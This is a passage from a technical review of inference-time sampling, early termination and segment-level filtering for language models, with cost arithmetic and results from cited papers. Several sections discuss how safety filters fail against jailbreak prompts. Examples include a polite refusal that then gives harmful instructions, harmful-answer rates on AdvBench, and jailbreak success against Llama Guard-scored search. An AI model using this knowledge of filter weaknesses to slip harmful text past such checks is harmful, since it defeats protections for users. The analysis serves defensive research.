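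Stopping weak candidates early is difficult partly because an ordinary reward model rates a partial text as it stands rather than forecasting how good the finished text will be. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), a paper on coding agents, defines the ideal score of an unfinished run as the probability that it will succeed if the same generator continues it. Sun and colleagues suggest training reward models to make such forecasts. *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) trains a reward model to score partial and complete texts consistently, and gives less weight to short openings, which are harder to judge.

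### Speculative rejection

Speculative rejection, the method that Sun and colleagues introduced, is a cheaper approximation of best-of-n for large n. It works as follows:

1. The system starts more candidates than the accelerator could hold if all of them ran to full length.
2. It extends them in parallel until memory is nearly full.
3. The reward model scores every partial text.
4. The system stops the lowest-scoring fraction, α, which frees their memory.
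5. It continues the others and repeats the scoring and stopping each time memory fills up.
6. It releases the finished candidate with the highest final score.

The accelerator in the earlier memory example had room for about 450,000 tokens of cache beyond the shared prompt. Suppose the system starts 4,000 candidates on it, each 500 tokens long when finished, with α = 0.5. Memory fills when each candidate is about 112 tokens long, and the system drops to 2,000 candidates. Memory fills again at 225 tokens and at 450, and the system halves the candidates each time, so 500 finish. The system generates 450,000 + 225,000 + 225,000 + 25,000 = 925,000 tokens. Best-of-4,000 would generate 2,000,000 and need five such accelerators to hold all the candidates at once.

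A better cutoff could save many more tokens. Sun and colleagues generated 1,000 answers to one prompt with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and scored each at token 256 and again at the end. The answer with the highest final score had scored 2.92 at token 256. Stopping every candidate that scored below 2.92 at that point would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens and returned the same answer as best-of-1,000.

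No system can use this cutoff, because setting it requires knowing at token 256 which candidate will finish with the highest reward. A cutoff taken from another prompt won't work either, because the range of rewards differs so much between prompts. Speculative rejection therefore rejects a fraction α of the candidates in each round, which sets a new cutoff for each prompt and round. With α = 0.5, it stops half the candidates even if all of them are good or all of them are bad. A smaller α keeps more candidates and tends to reach higher final scores, but it takes slightly longer because the batches stay larger and the reward model runs more often.

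### The AlpacaFarm tests

Sun and colleagues tested speculative rejection on 100 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of user instructions. The largest best-of-n that fit on one H100, an Nvidia GPU with 80 GB of memory, was best-of-120. They repeatedly doubled n up to 3,840, which takes 32 GPUs to run in the same time. With the base version of Llama-3-8B and one of the reward models, speculative rejection on a single GPU reached a reward that best-of-n needed between 16 and 32 GPUs to match.

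They also had GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, compare the answers with those of best-of-120. A win rate of 50% means no improvement over best-of-120.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-480 | 61.3% | 58.9% | 50.5% |
| Best-of-960 | 67.5% | 59.2% | 50.4% |
| Best-of-3840 | 76.1% | 59.2% | 53.4% |
| Speculative rejection, α = 0.5 | 69.4% | 73.6% | 55.5% |

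Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained the least. Sun and colleagues explain that its extra training makes its answers better to begin with and shorter, so memory fills less often and there are fewer rejection rounds. Deployed chat models have also had this kind of training, so the gains on the two base models are probably larger than an operator would get on short answers.

The win rates don't follow n closely. On Mistral-7B, speculative rejection did about as well as best-of-960 and much worse than best-of-3840. On Llama-3-8B it beat best-of-3840 by 14 points, a surprising result for a method meant to approximate best-of-n. Best-of-n itself barely improved on that model between n = 480 and n = 3,840. Higher reward had evidently stopped producing answers that the judge rated higher, so reaching the same reward with fewer GPUs is weaker evidence of quality than it seems.

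The hardware comparison also has a weakness. Sun and colleagues wrote an efficient inference system for their own method but ran best-of-n with the standard generation function of a HuggingFace library. In a separate test that used the generator's own probability as the score, speculative rejection ran 76.9 times as fast as best-of-3840 on Mistral-7B. They attribute part of that surprising figure to an inefficiency in the library. They also report no error bars, citing the cost of the experiments. Claiming a factor of 16 to 32 over a well-tuned 2026 serving system would require a new measurement.

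Pu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Regenerative Decoding*, retested speculative rejection as a baseline for their own method. They used generators of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on math, science, multi-step question answering and general instructions, and measured right answers or win rates instead of reward. In the trade-off between compute and quality, speculative rejection used the least compute and best-of-n the most, with their method in between. This suggests that early stopping still saves much of the compute but loses some right answers. Pu and colleagues attribute the loss to discarding stopped candidates entirely, including their good openings. Their method keeps the opening and regenerates the rest.

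A busy server reduces the advantage further, because other users' requests take up the memory that speculative rejection would fill with extra candidates. Scoring partial texts also interrupts generation. In the system that Jeong and colleagues studied, scoring each candidate as soon as it finished a reasoning step required two to three times as many scoring calls as scoring candidates together, and the small calls used the GPU poorly. They therefore delay the calls and run them in large batches.

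They also use a safer stopping rule. If the search keeps only the top k candidates at each step, the system can stop a candidate once k others have outscored it at that step. This can't remove a candidate the search would have kept, because the rule compares scores of finished steps and doesn't forecast. Together with delayed scoring and a method for sharing computation between identical texts, the rule raised throughput to 2.18 times that of naive speculation for one pairing of generator and scorer.

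### Stopping inside a reasoning step

Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling*, apply early termination within individual reasoning steps. In beam search, the generator writes several versions of the next step, a process reward model (which scores individual steps) ranks them, and the search extends only the best. They instead score each version after its first 32, 64 or 128 tokens and complete only the most promising ones. They report 1.4 to 9 times fewer arithmetic operations on math problems "without degrading final performance".

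They support this with a guarantee. Let N be the number of versions, Δ the smallest gap between the expected partial score of the truly best version and that of any rival, and σ the size of the noise. The probability of wrongly stopping the best version is then at most

(N − 1) × exp(−Δ²/(4σ²))

The proof assumes that the noise is independent between versions and rarely extreme, that expected partial scores rank the versions in the same order as expected final scores, and that Δ is above zero. An operator would mostly want to know whether the second assumption holds, which the proof doesn't show. The bound is also useful only when the gap Δ is large. For N = 64 and a risk of 1%, Δ²/(4σ²) has to be at least ln(63/0.01) = 8.75, so the gap must be about 5.9 times the noise. The two best of 64 versions will often be much closer than that. Losing the best one then makes little difference if the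 runner-up survives, but the guarantee doesn't cover that case.

Cheshmi and colleagues also offer a toy model for choosing when to check. If every token adds an independent random amount to the score, the correlation between the score after τ tokens and the score after all L tokens is √(τ/L). A correlation of 0.8 then requires a check at 0.8² = 64% of the full length, which saves at most 36% of the tokens. They measured a correlation of about 0.78 at 32 tokens and above 0.9 at 64. In the toy model, 0.78 at 32 tokens implies a full length of 32/0.78² = 53 tokens, so the high correlations may reflect checks made more than halfway through short steps. They are weak evidence about a check at token 50 of a 500-token answer, where the toy model gives a correlation of √0.1 = 0.32.

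The detailed results don't fully support the claim that no accuracy is lost. On SAT math problems with four versions per step and one of the two scorers, checking at 32 tokens used 5.5 times fewer operations but lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy from 37.14% to 30.84%. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the same model's accuracy fell from 46.20% to 39.63%. The losses were mostly smaller with 64 versions per step, but on MATH-500 the 32-token check then used only 6% fewer operations (189.23 × 10^18 against 202.27 × 10^18).

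Qwen2.5-3B did much better. With 64 candidates and a check at 128 tokens, its accuracy on SAT math rose from 51.4% to 56.84% with fewer than half the operations. Cheshmi and colleagues attribute the difference to Qwen's long, exploratory reasoning, which leaves more bad text for the check to prevent. An operator would have to measure the effect on their own generator.

### How much early termination can save

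How much early termination can save depends on when the check happens and how rare good candidates are. If the acceptance rate s is 0.01 and every answer runs to 500 tokens, the system generates 500/0.01 = 50,000 tokens per accepted answer without early termination. In this example, an added check at token 50 stops every failing candidate but also 10% of the good ones.

- The share of candidates that survive the check is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, so the system needs 1/0.009 = 111 draws on average instead of 100.
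- Each draw uses 50 tokens before the check, or 50/0.009 = 5,556 tokens per accepted answer.
- The one survivor uses another 450 tokens.

The total is 5,556 + 450 = 6,006 tokens, 8.3 times fewer than before. In general, if answers have L tokens, the check comes at token c and it wrongly stops a share w of good candidates, the cost per accepted answer is

c / (s(1 − w)) + (L − c)

| Acceptance rate s | Tokens without early termination | Tokens with it | Saving |
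|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 561 | 1.8 times |
| 0.1 | 5,000 | 1,006 | 5.0 times |
| 0.01 | 50,000 | 6,006 | 8.3 times |
| 0.001 | 500,000 | 56,006 | 8.9 times |

Early termination can reduce compute by at most a factor of L/c = 500/50 = 10, because every candidate has to reach the check. If the check wrongly stops 10% of good candidates, the limit is 9. Compute still grows almost in proportion to 1/s as s falls, and early termination only divides it by a roughly constant factor. With this check, a prompt with s = 0.001 takes slightly more compute than a prompt with s = 0.01 takes without early termination.

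Because stopped candidates use few tokens, the check can save many tokens overall even if it wrongly stops good candidates. If it stopped half of the good ones, an accepted answer at s = 0.01 would take 50/0.005 + 450 = 10,450 tokens, still 4.8 times fewer than with no check. The greater harm may be to the answers users get, because the good ones that survive are those with openings the scorer favors.

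Stopping early cuts the cost by a factor of 4.1, compared with 8.3 for tokens, because it doesn't reduce the cost of processing the 4,000-token prompt. At the cached prices from the earlier bill, a candidate stopped at token 50 costs $0.0008 to process the prompt, $0.001 to generate 50 tokens and $0.00046 for the classifier to process the policy, prompt and partial text and output a verdict. The total is $0.00226, a fifth of the $0.011305 for a complete candidate. The 111 draws cost $0.251, finishing and rechecking the survivor costs $0.0095, and storing the prompt adds $0.0192, for a total of $0.28. Without early termination, the total is 100 × $0.011305 + $0.0192 = $1.15.

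### Results on longer reasoning

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, so much more of each candidate is still unwritten at the time of the check. Bi, Luo and colleagues tested several kinds of check on such models, with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters, in *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning* (2026). For each problem, the model started 64 candidates, and the system kept 8 of them after 2,048 tokens.

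The same kind of arithmetic predicts the token counts. Running all 64 candidates to the check at 2,048 tokens takes 64 × 2,048 = 131,072 tokens. On one set of competition math problems, candidates from an 8-billion-parameter generator averaged about 25,000 tokens, so finishing eight of them takes about 22,968 more tokens each, or 184,000 in all. The predicted total is 315,000. Bi and colleagues measured 311,700 with their best check, 81% less than the 1.6 million tokens needed to finish all 64. On a set of graduate-level science questions, gpt-oss-20b averaged only about 4,300 tokens per candidate, so the check came almost halfway through. Even stopping all 64 candidates there would have saved only 53%, and the measured saving was 48%.

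Whether the right candidates survived depended on the scorer. Stopping 56 of 64 candidates at random would not change the survivors' average accuracy, so a useful scorer has to raise it. Separate judge models, which reward-filtered sampling normally uses as scorers, failed to raise accuracy in 8 of 16 combinations of generator and math test, though many of the differences were small enough to be noise. Rules based on the surface of the text, such as similarity between candidates, did worse.

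Bi and colleagues propose a check called STOP, which raised average accuracy in all 20 combinations they tested. STOP adds a few special tokens to the end of the partial text, and a small trained module added to the generator turns the generator's internal state into a score. The training label for each partial text was the share of 32 continuations written by the generator that reached the right answer, which is close to the ideal score described above. With a 1.5-billion-parameter generator on problems from the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, STOP raised average accuracy from 30.1% to 37.9%, compared with 32.5% for a separate judge.

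STOP also adds little computation because it reuses the generator's key-value cache. With a 7-billion-parameter generator on an H100, one check took 0.20 seconds, compared with 1.13 seconds for a separate judge that reprocessed the text. *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026) likewise trains a small scorer on the generator's internal states, and warns that simpler signals mislead because a model can be confident and wrong. An operator who buys access through an ordinary text interface can't see these internal states and must use a separate scorer.

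Bi and colleagues fitted a rule for what share of candidates to keep. The recommended share falls when the check comes later or the token budget is larger. For answers of about 8,650 tokens, a check at 2,048 and a budget of 158,000 tokens, it is about 10%. For 12,000-token answers, a check at about 3,000 and a budget of 275,000, it is about 30%. The fit comes from one small generator on two benchmarks, so it is at best a starting point for a pilot. They haven't tested STOP with more than one check per candidate or with 1,000 or more candidates. Their results concern correct answers to exam questions, so a safety operator would need to train the module on harmful and harmless completions instead.

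### When the fault comes at the end

In the derivation, every failing candidate already looked bad at token 50. But a 500-token answer can be sound until its last two lines, where it adds a dangerous instruction. At token 50 it looks the same as a good answer, so a check that wrongly stops 10% of good candidates also stops only 10% of candidates like this. The other 90% run to full length and fail the final check. With s = 0.01 and everything else unchanged, the compute needed depends on how many of the failing candidates have late faults.

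| Failing candidates with late faults | Tokens per accepted answer |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6,006 |
| 5% | 8,233 |
| 20% | 14,916 |
| 50% | 28,281 |
| 100% | 50,556 |

For the 20% row, the share of draws that look good at the check is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.208, so each draw uses an average of 50 + 0.9 × 0.208 × 450 = 134.24 tokens. Dividing by 0.009, the share of draws that are good and pass the check, gives 14,916 tokens per accepted candidate. Late faults in a fifth of the failures raise this number more than wrongly stopping half the good candidates would. If all the faults come late, using the check is worse than having no check, because it stops good candidates as often as bad ones.

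Checking more often helps only with faults that appear before the end. Suppose faults are equally likely to appear anywhere in the answer and a scorer catches each one at once, with no false alarms. The 99 failing candidates per accepted answer then use 250 tokens each on average, and the total is 99 × 250 + 500 = 25,250 tokens, so even a perfect scorer only roughly halves the generation cost. The checks also cost money. Ten checks on a 500-token answer, each reprocessing the policy, the prompt and the text so far, cost $0.0048 at the Haiku prices, nearly half the $0.01 it costs to generate the answer. A classifier built to process text as it streams can avoid most of that reprocessing.

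Cheshmi and colleagues name code that backtracks and creative writing as tasks where quality may become apparent late. Agents, which carry out a task through a series of actions, vary in how early their success can be predicted. *Divergent Paths* (2026) trained a model to predict from an unfinished run whether the agent would succeed, and stopped the run only when the prediction was confident. On two tests of tool use, it stopped 45% and 37% of runs early, saving 20% and 16% of all steps, and its predictions for those runs were right 84% and 90% of the time. On a test in which the agent acts as a doctor, the predictions were close to chance at every confidence level, though fewer runs were stopped. At a lower confidence threshold, the predictor stopped 25% of runs on that test, compared with 69% and 56% on the tool-use tests. Savings of 16–20% are much smaller than the eightfold or greater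 savings that seem possible when every fault is visible at the start.

For a safety filter, the final check therefore has to stay in place however well a candidate scores partway through. Early termination can still discard the acceptable candidates before that check. Suppose a user's trick prompt produces 100 candidates. Ten refuse bluntly, 30 open with a polite refusal but then give the harmful instructions anyway, and 60 comply from the first line. If the scorer ranks the polite openings highest, two rounds with α = 0.5 leave 25 candidates, all from the group of 30. Best-of-100 with an accurate final score would have released one of the blunt refusals. Speculative rejection has already stopped all ten, so it releases the instructions unless the system also abstains when no finished text meets a threshold.

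## Filtering a response segment by segment

Early termination saves tokens on a failing candidate, but it throws away any good text that came before the fault. Segment-level filtering keeps that text. The system generates a short segment of the answer, scores the text so far, and redraws only the latest segment if the score is too low. Once a segment passes, the generator continues from it.

### How much redrawing one segment saves

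Suppose an answer has 10 segments and each passes with probability 0.7, whatever came before it. A complete answer passes only if all 10 segments do, which has probability 0.7^10 ≈ 0.028. Whole-response filtering therefore needs 1/0.7^10 ≈ 35.4 candidates on average, or 354 segments. Segment filtering needs an average of 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43 draws per position, or 14.3 segments in all, about 25 times fewer.

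Early termination falls in between. If the system checks each segment and starts over at the first failure, an attempt lasts (1 − 0.7^10)/0.3 = 3.24 segments on average, so 35.4 attempts take 115 segments.

| Segments in the answer | Whole-response filtering | Early termination | Segment filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 17 | 7 |
| 10 | 354 | 115 | 14 |
| 20 | 25,065 | 4,174 | 29 |

For an answer of K segments that each pass with probability q, whole-response filtering generates K/q^K segments on average, and segment filtering generates K/q. The number of segments generated therefore grows exponentially with the answer's length under whole-response filtering, but only linearly under segment filtering.

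This gain depends on two conditions. Faults must be detectable by the end of the segment that contains them, because otherwise the system keeps the faulty segment and redraws only later ones, which doesn't repair the fault. The accepted segments must also leave a fair chance of a good ending, because the system never goes back to change them.

### Beginnings with no good ending

The second condition can easily fail on harmful requests. For example, a response may open with a promise to explain something in three steps. This opening passes the filter because it contains nothing harmful, but nearly every continuation then gives the harmful steps.

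Suppose a tenth of accepted first segments are traps like this, only 1 in 10,000 of the second segments drawn after them passes, and everything else is as before. With segment filtering, the mean number of segments drawn rises from 14 to 14.3 + 0.1 × 9,999 = 1,014. With whole-response filtering, it rises only from 354 to 393, because the first segment is discarded with the rest of the failed candidate.

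A cap on redraws solves most of the problem if the system restarts the whole answer when it reaches the cap. With a cap of 10 draws per segment, an ordinary segment almost never reaches it (0.3^10 = 0.0006%). Each trap wastes an average of 11.4 draws, 1.4 for the opening and 10 failed draws after it. There are 0.1/0.9 = 0.11 traps per finished answer, so the system draws an average of 14.3 + 0.11 × 11.4 = 15.6 segments per finished answer.

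*Adaptive Blockwise Search* describes a different kind of cap, where the system keeps the best candidate for the segment after a fixed number of draws and continues. This can send the user text that failed the filter, as can releasing the least bad of several complete answers, so a safety filter should restart or abstain instead.

The same paper also tests whether drawing more candidates for early segments helps. Its method keeps the highest-scoring candidate for each segment, with no threshold. A schedule might draw 6, 3, 2 and 1 candidates for four successive segments instead of 3 for each. For the same total number of draws, schedules that favored early segments beat uniform ones, and uniform ones beat schedules that favored late segments. This held on two harmlessness datasets, a sentiment task and grade-school math. However, extra draws can't help when the scorer gives a high score to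 a segment that leads to a poor response.

### A different mix of answers

Segment filtering also changes how often users get each passing answer, even when every opening can be finished. Suppose the generator starts half its answers with opening A and half with opening B, and both openings pass. After A, 90% of endings pass, and after B, 10% do. With whole-response filtering, 45% of all draws start with A and pass (0.5 × 0.9), and 5% start with B and pass (0.5 × 0.1), so users see A 90% of the time. Segment filtering keeps the accepted opening and redraws only the ending, so users see A and B equally often. The two methods give the same mix of answers only if endings are equally likely to pass after every accepted opening.

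Segment filtering also moves the output further from the generator's distribution. The KL divergence is ln(1/0.5) = 0.69 for whole-response filtering and 0.5 × ln(1/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(1/0.1) = 1.20 for segment filtering. The additional B answers all pass the filter, but most endings after B are bad, so a filter that makes errors will release more bad text after B.

### CARDS and STARS

*Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced CARDS, a segment filter that uses the generator's uncertainty to decide where segments end. Before each token, CARDS computes the entropy of the generator's next-token distribution, which is high when many tokens are plausible. Entropy tends to be low in the middle of a phrase and high at the start of a new one, so CARDS ends the segment when the entropy reaches a threshold. This is meant to give the reward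 model complete units of meaning, which it scores more accurately than text cut off at an arbitrary point. CARDS also cuts off segments that exceed a length limit, such as 32 tokens.

CARDS accepts a segment if the score r of the text so far, including that segment, is at least a target τ. If r is below τ, it accepts the segment with probability exp((r − τ)/β). With the paper's setting of β = 0.7, a segment that leaves the score 1 point below the target has a 24% chance of being accepted. The target rises as the answer gets longer because longer texts tend to score higher.

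Li and colleagues measured the cost on HH-RLHF prompts, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama generator and a reward model of similar size, with answers of up to 128 tokens. Each generator pass produces one token.

| Method | Generator passes per answer | Scorer passes per answer | Minutes per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-response threshold rejection | 2,554 | 20 | 224.3 |
| Scoring 40 options for every token | 128 | 5,120 | 238.7 |
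| CARDS | 833 | 39 | 75.8 |

CARDS took 66% less time than whole-response rejection, and its answers scored higher (8.30 against 7.68). Whole-response rejection generated almost exactly 20 full-length answers per prompt, which suggests it nearly always reached a cap of 20 without accepting any. CARDS used as many generator passes as it would take to generate 6.5 full-length answers.

These savings came with little protection against harmful requests. On AdvBench, a set of such requests, the Llama generator gave harmful answers 100% of the time without filtering and 93% of the time with CARDS. For a Mistral generator, the rate fell from 71% to 63%. The reward model scored general helpfulness and harmlessness, and CARDS could not abstain. Its acceptance rule is also too lenient for a safety filter. In a separate test, a strict threshold raised the average reward from 8.71 to 9.01 but required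 46% more generator passes and 60% more time.

CARDS is also hard to run on many requests at once, because their segments end at different times. Li and colleagues tried ending all segments in a batch together, based on the batch's average uncertainty. Going from one request at a time to four lowered the average reward from 12.17 to 9.74.

*STARS* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by checking every K tokens, regardless of the generator's uncertainty. All requests in a batch reach the check together, so none waits for the longest segment. The fixed schedule also limits how many tokens are wasted when the generator is confidently wrong. CARDS delays the check when entropy is low, whereas a rejection in STARS discards at most K tokens.

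With 64 requests in a batch on one A6000 GPU, Quamar and colleagues measured the following:

| Method | Accepted tokens per second | Tokens wasted per rejection |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 210 | none |
| CARDS | 120.5 | 45.2 |
| STARS, K = 15 | 185 | 15 |
| STARS, K = 30 | 195 | 30 |

STARS was about 54% faster than CARDS at K = 15, but this overstates how fast a strict filter would be. If checking doesn't speed up generation, a fall from 210 to 185 accepted tokens per second means the filter rejected at most 12% of the tokens. The answers in this test were also hardly better than unfiltered ones, with win rates of 51.2% for STARS and 51.5% for CARDS. The figure of 45.2 wasted tokens is hard to reconcile with the 32-token limit that Li and colleagues describe.

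In their main quality comparison, Quamar and colleagues report much larger gains over unfiltered answers than in the speed test, and they don't explain the difference. CARDS did better than STARS in this comparison. With the Llama generator, its answers won or tied 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.2% for STARS. With Mistral, the figures were 69.8% and 64.5%. STARS probably makes better use of a busy server, with some loss of quality, but how much faster it is at a useful rejection rate is still unknown.

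### How scoring errors compound

A segment filter makes many decisions per answer, and any of them can be wrong. Suppose 30% of segments are bad, and the filter passes all the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. Bad segments then make up 0.015/0.715 = 2.1% of accepted segments, and 1 − 0.979^10 = 19% of ten-segment answers contain at least one. A whole-response filter with the same error rates would do worse here, because so few of its draws are acceptable. Still, the share of segment-filtered answers that contain a bad segment rises with the length of the answer.

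*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies how filtering by segment changes the mix of answers. When answers either pass or fail, the ideal partial score described earlier (the chance of an acceptable finish) is 0.9 for opening A and 0.1 for opening B. Accepting each opening in proportion to its score would restore the 90–10 split. Rohatgi and colleagues show that with ideal scores at every step, this procedure exactly reproduces the distribution from whole-response filtering and can take exponentially less computation.

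In practice, developers have to estimate these scores, usually by training a scorer on sample continuations. Rohatgi and colleagues show how small errors build up, using the example of a generator that picks *a*, *b* or *c* with equal probability at each step. An answer is acceptable if it contains no *c*. Suppose the scorer is perfect except that it overrates texts by 10% when they end in *a*. The system then picks *a* with probability 1.1/2.1 = 52.4% instead of 50%. Over 100 steps, this adds 2.4 *a*'s on average, about half the standard deviation of 5, so the bias is hard to notice. Over 10,000 steps, it adds 238, nearly five times the standard deviation of 50, and the output distribution barely overlaps with the correct one.

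A score can also be accurate but arrive too late. In another of their examples, the score reflects the text as it was one step earlier, so it doesn't help choose the current step. A system that only moves forward therefore produces the same output as it would with no filter, while a system that can go back could use the score when it arrives a step later.

### Backtracking

Rohatgi and colleagues propose a method called VGB that can delete accepted text. At each step, it either removes the last piece or adds a new one, choosing at random in proportion to these weights:

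- Removing the last piece has a weight equal to the score of the current text.
- Adding a particular piece has a weight equal to the generator's probability for that piece times the score of the extended text.

If a trap opening scored 0.5 but its continuations average 0.01, the chance of removing it is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.01) = 98%. The restart rule in the earlier example is similar but cruder, because it discards the whole text, and only after ten failures.

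VGB's output converges to the whole-response distribution if every partial score is within a constant factor of the ideal and the system can check finished answers exactly. Errors no longer build up with length, but the method is slow. With ideal scores, the score of a text equals the average score of its continuations, so VGB removes pieces as often as it adds them. A random walk like this takes about H² steps to cover H pieces. The basic version may also stop on an unfinished text and have to run again, which raises the total to about H³ steps. A modified version needs only about H². Ignoring constant factors, an answer of 10 segments takes 100 steps with the modified version and 1,000 with the basic one. If the pieces are individual tokens, an answer of 500 tokens takes 250,000 and 125 million.

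The experiments are small, and Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits mostly require extra computation. In one test, a half-billion-parameter generator had to write 32 tokens of English without the letter "e". A forward-only filter can obey the rule at every token and still reach a point where only odd words fit. GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's texts as more coherent over a wide range of settings. VGB was also faster than the forward-only method on a synthetic task designed so that useful scores often arrive late. No one has yet shown that VGB is computationally practical for long answers from a large model.

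### The cost of frequent scoring

Segment filtering saves generator tokens but makes more scoring calls, so it can cost more on easy prompts. The example in the next table uses the 500-token answer, the 4,000-token prompt and the Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 prices from the earlier bill. Each 50-token segment costs $0.001 to generate and an average of $0.00048 to check. These figures exclude the cost of processing the prompt with the generator.

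| Pass rate per segment | Complete answers that pass | Whole-response filtering | Segment filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90% | $0.012 | $0.015 |
| 0.9 | 35% | $0.030 | $0.016 |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | $0.372 | $0.021 |

Segment filtering is cheaper than filtering complete answers when fewer than about 68% of complete answers pass. The threshold is lower for an operator who pays per call, because the generator must reprocess the prompt and accepted text for every segment. Shorter segments raise the cost further. Checking after each of the 500 tokens would cost about $0.24, 24 times the price of generating the answer.

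Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this problem in a safety setting in *SAFFRON-1*. They used Llama 3 8B as the generator and Llama Guard 3 1B, a small safety classifier, as the scorer, and tested them against a known jailbreak, a technique for making a model comply with harmful requests. At about 90 TFLOP of compute (90 trillion arithmetic operations), the jailbreak succeeded around 50% of the time with best-of-n, 70% with beam search, and 80% with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations as branches of a tree.

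These search methods often beat best-of-n on reasoning tasks. Here they spent much of their compute on scoring, because they call the scorer for many partial texts, while best-of-n calls it once per finished candidate. Even with cached text, scoring eight possible next tokens with a 1-billion-parameter model takes about as much arithmetic as generating one token with an 8-billion-parameter model. When Qiu and colleagues raised the number of continuations that beam search explored from two to four, the failure rate fell from 0.781 to 0.562, but compute rose from 122 to 320 TFLOP. The reported rates are all multiples of 1/32, which suggests a test set of only 32 prompts, so the gap between 0.5 and 0.7 would be about six prompts.

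Qiu and colleagues' remedy, SAFFRON-1, is a scorer that rates every possible next token in a single call, returning one number for each token in the vocabulary. An ordinary scorer would need 40 calls to compare 40 next tokens. They made SAFFRON-1 by fine-tuning Llama Guard to predict its own scores one token ahead, using 4 million examples. The search excludes tokens that never appeared in this training data, because the predictions for them are unreliable, and it shares the key-value cache between candidates that begin with the same text.

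They then compared the methods on a larger set of harmful requests, giving each about as much compute as best-of-32:

| Method | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| No filtering | 0.897 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 0.794 |
| Beam search | 0.758 |
| Best-of-n | 0.582 |
| SAFFRON-1 | 0.409 |

SAFFRON-1 needed roughly 60 TFLOP to bring the failure rate down to about 0.4, compared with 190 for best-of-n. SAFFRON-1 is a form of beam search, so this result supports the explanation that scoring calls were limiting the search methods.

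The new scorer works only with generators that split text into the same tokens, so an operator who changes the generator may have to train a new scorer. The generator wrote at most 32 tokens in these tests, so an answer could count as safe even if it would have turned harmful later. Even when the search kept 64 candidates at each step, the jailbreak succeeded 33.6% of the time. The search always returns its best candidate, so, like speculative rejection, it needs a final check and the option to abstain.

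## Deciding how many candidates to draw

Early termination and segment filtering reduce the compute each draw uses, but the operator still has to decide when to stop drawing for one prompt, how to divide a fixed budget among many prompts, and when to give up on a prompt that keeps failing.

### When to stop on one prompt

Economists know the stopping decision as the Pandora's box problem. Each box holds a random prize. The player pays a fixed fee to open a box, and can stop at any time and keep the best prize found so far. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) applies the problem to language models. Opening a box means generating and scoring a candidate, and the prize is its score.

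The best rule is to keep drawing while the expected improvement over the best score so far exceeds the cost of a draw. A candidate that scores below the current best counts as zero improvement, because the system can still release the earlier one. If the operator knows the distribution of scores, they can calculate the fair cap, which is the one score at which the expected improvement equals the cost of a draw. The system stops at the first candidate that scores above the fair cap, so optimal stopping is threshold rejection sampling with a threshold derived from the cost of a draw.

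Suppose scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and each draw carries a penalty of 0.02 on the same scale. If the best score so far is b, the next draw beats it with probability 1 − b, and by (1 − b)/2 on average when it does, so the expected improvement is (1 − b)²/2. At b = 0.5 this is 0.125, far more than the penalty. The expected improvement equals the penalty when 1 − b = √0.04 = 0.2, so the system should stop at the first score above 0.8.

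- A draw scores above 0.8 with probability 0.2, so the system needs 5 draws on average, which cost 5 × 0.02 = 0.10.
- The released score is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.8 and 1, so it averages 0.90.
- The net value is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80.

The highest of n uniform scores averages n/(n + 1), so best-of-n has a net value of n/(n + 1) − 0.02n. This is highest at n = 6, where it equals 0.857 − 0.12 = 0.737.

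To use this rule, the operator has to put a dollar value on quality. At the cached price of $0.0113 for each later candidate, a cost of 0.02 per draw implies that going from the worst possible score to the best is worth $0.0113/0.02 = $0.57. If that improvement were worth four times as much, the cost per draw would fall to 0.005, the threshold would rise to 0.9 and the mean number of draws would double to 10.

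Best-of-n needs 9 draws to match the average score of 0.90, so stopping at the right moment saves 4 of the 9 draws, or 44%. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026) show in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* that for uniform scores the saving over best-of-n is 1/2 − 1/(2n), which is always less than half. This formula applies to any reward model with continuous scores if the operator measures quality by percentile, since percentiles are uniform by definition. The 77% saving in the earlier example with s = 0.1 was larger because a pass/fail filter does not count the higher scores that best-of-44 gets from its extra draws.

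### Learning the score distribution while drawing

An operator doesn't know the score distribution for a new prompt, so Kalayci and colleagues estimate it during sampling. After a minimum number of draws, their algorithm fits a curve to the upper half of the scores, then updates the fit after each new draw. A fit to a few scores is unreliable, so the algorithm uses a deliberately high estimate of the fair cap so that it keeps drawing when the fit is uncertain. The margin added to the estimate shrinks as scores accumulate.

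The algorithm also has to deal with reward scales that differ from prompt to prompt. It sets a benchmark for each prompt, the estimated 99th percentile of the generator's scores on that prompt. A candidate at or above the benchmark is worth 1, and a candidate that scores d points below it is worth 2/(1 + e^d), which is twice the probability that people would prefer it to an answer at the benchmark. One point below is therefore worth 0.54, and two points below 0.24. (Kalayci and colleagues call this value an "acceptance rate", but it isn't the share of draws that pass a filter.)

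The tests used 200 prompts, 100 each from AlpacaFarm and HH-RLHF, with four generators of 7 to 9 billion parameters and two reward models, for 1,600 combinations in all. Each combination had 960 generated responses, replayed in 100 random orders. When the target value was 0.75 or higher, the adaptive rule matched best-of-n with 15–35% fewer draws, and it saved most at the strictest targets. In a separate test where both methods averaged the same number of draws, the adaptive rule's best score beat that of best-of-n in more than 54% of comparisons for most cost settings, where 50% would mean no advantage.

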